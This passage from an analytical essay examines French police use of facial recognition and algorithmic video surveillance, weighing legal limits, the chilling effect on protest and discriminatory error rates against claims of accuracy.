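The evidence is weakest for the last kind of spread, from detecting events to identifying people. The evaluation committee found no breach of the legal framework in the Olympic trial. Matthias Houllier of Wintics says his product's design rules out facial recognition, and he told Context that its crowd-movement feature could not be turned into a tool for recognising people by their walk. Daniel Leufer warned that a software update could make the wider infrastructure far more invasive.

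A test in Toulouse makes Leufer's point more concrete. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the city, which has 710 cameras, had let its municipal police test software from a company called Orasio, and that the test ended in early 2026. In May 2025 Orasio's co-founder, Florian Fournier, suggested that the law might one day allow a live video search for someone from a photograph, in a terrorist or other extreme case. He said the company was technologically ready. If he was right, the law is the main obstacle to that product. But he was speaking on a business television programme, where a founder has reason to sound confident, and he did not say whether the software would match faces or something else, such as clothing. There is no evidence that Toulouse used this function.

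The evaluation committee asked whether a future law should let software match people by appearance, such as by the colour of their clothes, so that staff could connect an abandoned bag with the person who left it. SNCF and the RATP already belong to a European research programme that includes this function. Matching by appearance would make the luggage alerts more useful, and would also let the software follow one person from camera to camera without identifying them by name.

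The BriefCam case shows that police may adopt surveillance tools before the law permits them. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that French law enforcement had covertly used facial recognition software from this Israeli company since 2015. The left-wing deputy Élisa Martin called its use illegal in her April 2026 question to the interior minister, *Usage prohibé de logiciels de reconnaissance faciale par les forces de l'ordre*. Police bought the software eight years before the Olympic law, so the Games cannot have caused the purchase. Nor did the Games lead to the police's separate use of facial recognition on photographs, which also began before 2023. The case supports Roux's distrust of legal limits better than it supports her claim that the Games prepare the way for facial recognition.

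The political pressure she described exists. On 12 June 2023, less than a month after the Olympic law, the Sénat passed a bill on biometric recognition in public space. The CNIL had warned in 2019 that experiments should not have the aim or effect of accustoming people to intrusive surveillance. The evaluation committee addresses this fear in part 5.4.5 of its report. It accepts that nobody should pass over the risk to fundamental rights in silence, but says the outcome will depend on a future political choice outside its remit. That position is reasonable for an evaluation committee, but it doesn't rebut Roux's prediction, because she expects politicians to make that choice.

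She was too pessimistic when she said it is too late to object once a tool is in use. According to Martin, the Disclose report led to an interior ministry inquiry, which ended the use of BriefCam. An administrative court also overturned a decision by the mayor of Moirans, a town near Grenoble, to use the same software. But by then the police had been using BriefCam for about eight years, and it had become public only because journalists reported it.

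## Police facial recognition in France: protest, expression and discrimination

French police officers can run a facial recognition search in the street from a NEO phone (*nouvel équipement opérationnel*, new operational equipment), which is standard issue for police and gendarmes. An officer photographs someone, and software from the German company Cognitec compares the face with portraits in the TAJ, the national file of people involved in criminal investigations. In March 2026 Disclose, which had exposed the BriefCam case, revealed that officers were running these searches during ordinary identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*.

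Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook, told Disclose about a check in central Marseille in April 2025, an account retold in La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026). He said officers pointed their phones at him and the people he was with, took pictures and did not ask for his papers. They left him alone once they saw that he was in France legally. According to Martin's question to the interior minister, police in Paris forced a protester leaving a pro-Palestinian rally on the place de la République to submit to a facial recognition check.

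Both accounts come from people Disclose interviewed, but the police's own inspectorate reported in 2023 that officers frequently consulted the TAJ during street checks. It warned that NEO phones could increase unjustified consultations.

Searches of the TAJ with facial recognition rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024. The 2024 total includes lawful searches by investigators, and nobody knows how many were illegal. The facial recognition software on NEO phones may not explain much of the rise. Disclose reports that the phones have had it since January 2022, but L'Essor de la Gendarmerie, a newspaper for gendarmes, says they got it only in 2025.

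The file covers about 17 million suspects and 48 million victims, but it holds facial portraits only of suspects and missing people. Estimates of the number of portraits range from 8 million to 16.9 million. According to La Quadrature du Net's legal guide *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d’identité* (2026), the suspects include people who were never charged or were acquitted. In October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries because too many entries were wrong.

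### What the law allows

The interior ministry told La Brèche that facial recognition in the TAJ is authorised "en temps différé", meaning after the event, and that it regularly reminds officers of the rules. The legal basis is a 2012 decree that lets the file hold front-facing photographs suitable for facial recognition. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld this use in 2022. In the lecture *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France*, Lelieur (2024) likewise classed comparing a suspect's picture with the TAJ as legal, and facial recognition on municipal street cameras as illegal.

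The code of criminal procedure allows only individually authorised officers to use the file, and only for investigations. A 2022 police circular also ruled out facial recognition during identity checks, particularly on mobile devices. If someone cannot or will not prove their identity, police may hold them for up to four hours, but may photograph them only as a last resort and with a magistrate's permission.

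La Quadrature du Net thinks that even the investigative use is unlawful, because a decree mentions it only in passing, without specifying who may search for a face, in what circumstances or under whose supervision. This objection is serious because the European Court of Human Rights criticised Russia for lacking limits of this kind. French law is better than Russia's because it restricts access to the file, but it has few rules specifically about face searches.

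L'Essor defends the tool as an aid to investigation. In an internal memo, the gendarmerie tells users to examine the suggested photographs carefully and not to treat a match as evidence. L'Essor says that only officers with judicial powers have access, and that an internal monitoring tool called Citar has helped reduce improper searches since December 2025. But it also lists identity checks on people who have no identification on them or refuse to show it as a legitimate use, and says these can happen on the spot. A quick match could spare someone a trip to the police station, but this use is still hard to reconcile with the 2022 circular.

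Police continued using facial recognition during identity checks despite the circular. In April 2026 the minister said this was forbidden and that he had given instructions to end it, but the practice continued. Disclose published a second investigation on 7 July, which the left-wing deputy Antoine Léaument summarised in a question to the minister. According to Léaument, in *Reconnaissance faciale*, several officers admitted using the function every day, and some said they had received no recent order to stop. The CNIL has begun its own inspections.

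### The protests of October 2026

The government soon had a stronger reason to use the technology. On 17 October 2026, a protest movement started by secondary-school pupils and joined by cost-of-living campaigners turned violent in some cities. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, admitted "une perte de contrôle" (a loss of control) and offered his resignation, which the president refused, according to RTL's *Je suis responsable de tout* (2026).

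Police then searched the footage for looters. They used a tool called Système V, which can search thousands of hours of video from a simple prompt, according to Filankembo (2026) in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*. A prompt might describe a red jacket rather than a face, so this was not necessarily facial recognition.

The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced facial recognition. La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) reports that he said it would be used to identify participants in the movement. This is the association's paraphrase, and he may have meant something narrower. RTL's *On ne vote pas quand on a pillé* (2026) reports that he asked prosecutors to seek the loss of civic rights for rioters and looters.

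It matters which kind of search he meant. If an investigator takes one face from a video of a looted shop and compares it with the TAJ, that is the kind of criminal investigation the file exists for, and the other marchers remain anonymous. If software extracts every face from the footage and searches for them all, the police end up with a list of demonstrators. There is a precedent for at least the first kind of search, since French police have already used facial recognition to identify a protester at Sainte-Soline, according to La Quadrature du Net's guide.

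Roux does not appear to have commented publicly on the NEO phones or on Darmanin's announcement, though both are test cases for her argument. But an amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited Amnesty's research on facial recognition alongside the Disclose revelations, and called for a law that explicitly bans the technology.

### Does surveillance keep people away?

The October protests show how the chilling effect that Roux describes could work. A pupil deciding whether to march cannot control who films the crowd. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) lists street cameras, shop cameras, drones and the thousands of videos that protesters post themselves. The pupil may not know whether the TAJ contains their photograph, or how widely the police will search. They can avoid the risk of being identified by staying at home, and may reason that one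 absence hardly changes the size of a march.

The government wants to deter looters, and nobody's rights suffer if a looter stays at home. The chilling effect concerns people who would have marched peacefully but stay away, and it is hard to measure because their decision leaves no record.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months, before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by about 20%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Because reading an encyclopedia is lawful, this fits the definition of a chilling effect. But a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have raised interest in terrorism shortly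 before the revelations. The findings also may not apply to protests, since reading alone at home is very different from marching with friends.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, comes closer to Roux's subject. It combines records of nearly three million government contracts with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, which makes a simple comparison of places misleading, so the economists looked at how protest changed with the weather. Fine weather normally brings more protest, but the increase was smaller in places that had previously bought more of the technology.

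This is good evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest, although a peaceful marcher risks much less in France than in China. Penney's result suggests that some deterrence can occur in a democracy too, even without arrests. Together, the two findings make Roux's claim plausible, but neither shows how large the effect would be on French demonstrations.

### Why people can approve and still stay away

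The French evaluation committee studied public opinion on AI video surveillance through a survey and qualitative research. Its report describes the public as "insuffisamment informé mais intéressé" (insufficiently informed but interested) and notes that the operators received very little feedback from the public. The lack of feedback is weak evidence that people were comfortable with the surveillance, since someone who avoids a station or a rally has no reason to tell the operator.

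In polls, approval of facial recognition depends on its purpose. The Gendarmerie nationale's research note *Facial recognition* cites a 2017 Odoxa poll in which 85% supported using the technology to detect people on a security watch list at major events. The note concludes that support is overwhelming only when the aim is to reduce a serious risk that is clearly limited in time and place. It also says that young people and minorities feel more threatened by misuse.

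Public approval of police facial recognition and its deterrent effect on protest can both be high. When people are polled on whether the police should have a tool, most probably picture it finding a terrorist. Someone deciding whether to go to a march has to consider what the tool might do to them. In a 2019 survey of just over 1,000 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 57% found police use of facial recognition acceptable. Yet 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, but the survey shows that majority support doesn't answer Roux's argument, because the cameras may still deter a minority from marching.

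### Three ways to discriminate

Facial recognition may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that British police use to search their national database, and published the results in December 2025. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced a match.

| Group | False positive rate | False positives per 10,000 searches |
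|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

These rates are for one threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. An officer is supposed to review each result, so 990 false positives do not mean 990 wrongful arrests. But the gaps are very large, and the algorithm came from Cognitec, which supplies the French tool. The French police may use a different version and settings, so the same rates cannot be assumed for France. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* (2026) reports that the Home Office acknowledged bias in the British algorithm and that the data protection regulator was examining it.

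Street photographs probably increase the risk of misidentification. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that faces turned away from the camera, uneven light and low resolution already cause problems at border crossings, and that handheld phones are likely to produce more of all three. In France, Léaument cites a young woman who spent several weeks in immigration detention after police mistook her for someone else, and an environmental activist whom prosecutors pursued under a false identity.

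Police can also discriminate with software that is equally accurate for everyone, by using it more on some people than on others. La Quadrature du Net's guide cites a survey by the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, which found that young Black or Arab men were four times as likely to face an identity check. If the software wrongly matches 1% of people in every group, and police check 100 people in one group and 400 in another of the same size, they produce one false match in the first and four in the second.

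There is good reason to expect the phones to follow this pattern. Human Rights Watch's *They Talk to Us Like We're Dogs* describes police stops of Black and Arab youths without any sign of wrongdoing. According to Léaument, officers told Disclose that they used facial recognition mainly on young people from working-class neighbourhoods, people they perceived as foreign or from minorities, and environmental or left-wing activists. Some officers thought it encouraged discriminatory checks. These are testimonies, and the police have published no count of face searches by group to compare them with. Checks have also become more common across the population. More than a quarter of people reported at least one stop in the previous five years, up from 16% in 2016, according to The Connexion's *More identity checks and less police trust outlined in report*, which also notes an increase among business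 professionals.

The software can identify only people whose portraits are in the TAJ, so if two people loot the same shop and only one is in the file, only that person can be matched. Where police have investigated some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, more matches will come from those neighbourhoods, including matches to people no court convicted.

In 2022, Amnesty International reported that New York residents in areas with more police stop-and-frisk searches were also more exposed to cameras that can feed facial recognition. It also found that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of these cameras rose with the share of non-white residents. These findings show where people were exposed, but not how often police searched for a resident's face or whether the matches were right. Amnesty also went to court for records of police surveillance at the 2020 Black Lives Matter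 protests, which the police had refused to release. In 2022, a judge ordered them to disclose more than 2,700 of the records.

Software like that used for the Olympics can discriminate through its rules. One of the eight events it was meant to detect was a person on the ground. That rule would repeatedly flag someone who sleeps on a station floor, even if the software worked perfectly and had no information about the person's ethnicity or income. An alert for abandoned objects could also repeatedly flag someone who leaves their belongings in a corner for an hour. This danger was mostly hypothetical in the French trial, because the police gave up on detecting people on the ground after the set-up phase.

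The evaluation committee examined non-discrimination in part 5.4.3 of its report and concluded in the same chapter that the trial, as it stood, did not harm civil liberties in its design or use. That is a reasonable view of software that identified nobody and rarely led to an intervention. But it offers no reassurance about the NEO phones, which the committee did not assess and which are meant to identify people by their faces.

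### Would better accuracy solve the problem?

Supporters of facial recognition can reply that software improves, and the British case is partial evidence for this. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing. If such results also hold for phone photographs taken at night, they would answer the objection about unequal error rates. Such an algorithm might have prevented the detention of the woman in France.

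Accuracy and fairness also depend on the settings police choose. British forces had raised the matching threshold to reduce bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police chiefs had the change reversed because they were losing leads.

Even perfectly accurate software would not change whom the police choose to check. The phone evidently identified Ahmed correctly, and he objects that officers photographed him, a teenager, in the street without asking for his papers. Better detection would not help a homeless man if the software were set to report anyone lying down.

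A low error rate does not make a search proportionate. British police scanned about 500,000 faces in a six-month live trial and received a single alert, which was false, according to Rahouadj (2026), in *Reconnaissance faciale*. That error rate is very low, but the trial found nobody. Other deployments have done better. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, about one for every 39,000 faces. It also reports that the Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May.

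Defending facial recognition as accurate can even strengthen the objection that it deters protest. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Protesters who expect the software to fail have little reason to stay at home, but those who expect it to work must trust the police to search only for looters. After the NEO revelations, that trust depends on whether the CNIL's inspections and the gendarmerie's monitoring can stop officers from doing what a circular and a minister had already forbidden.
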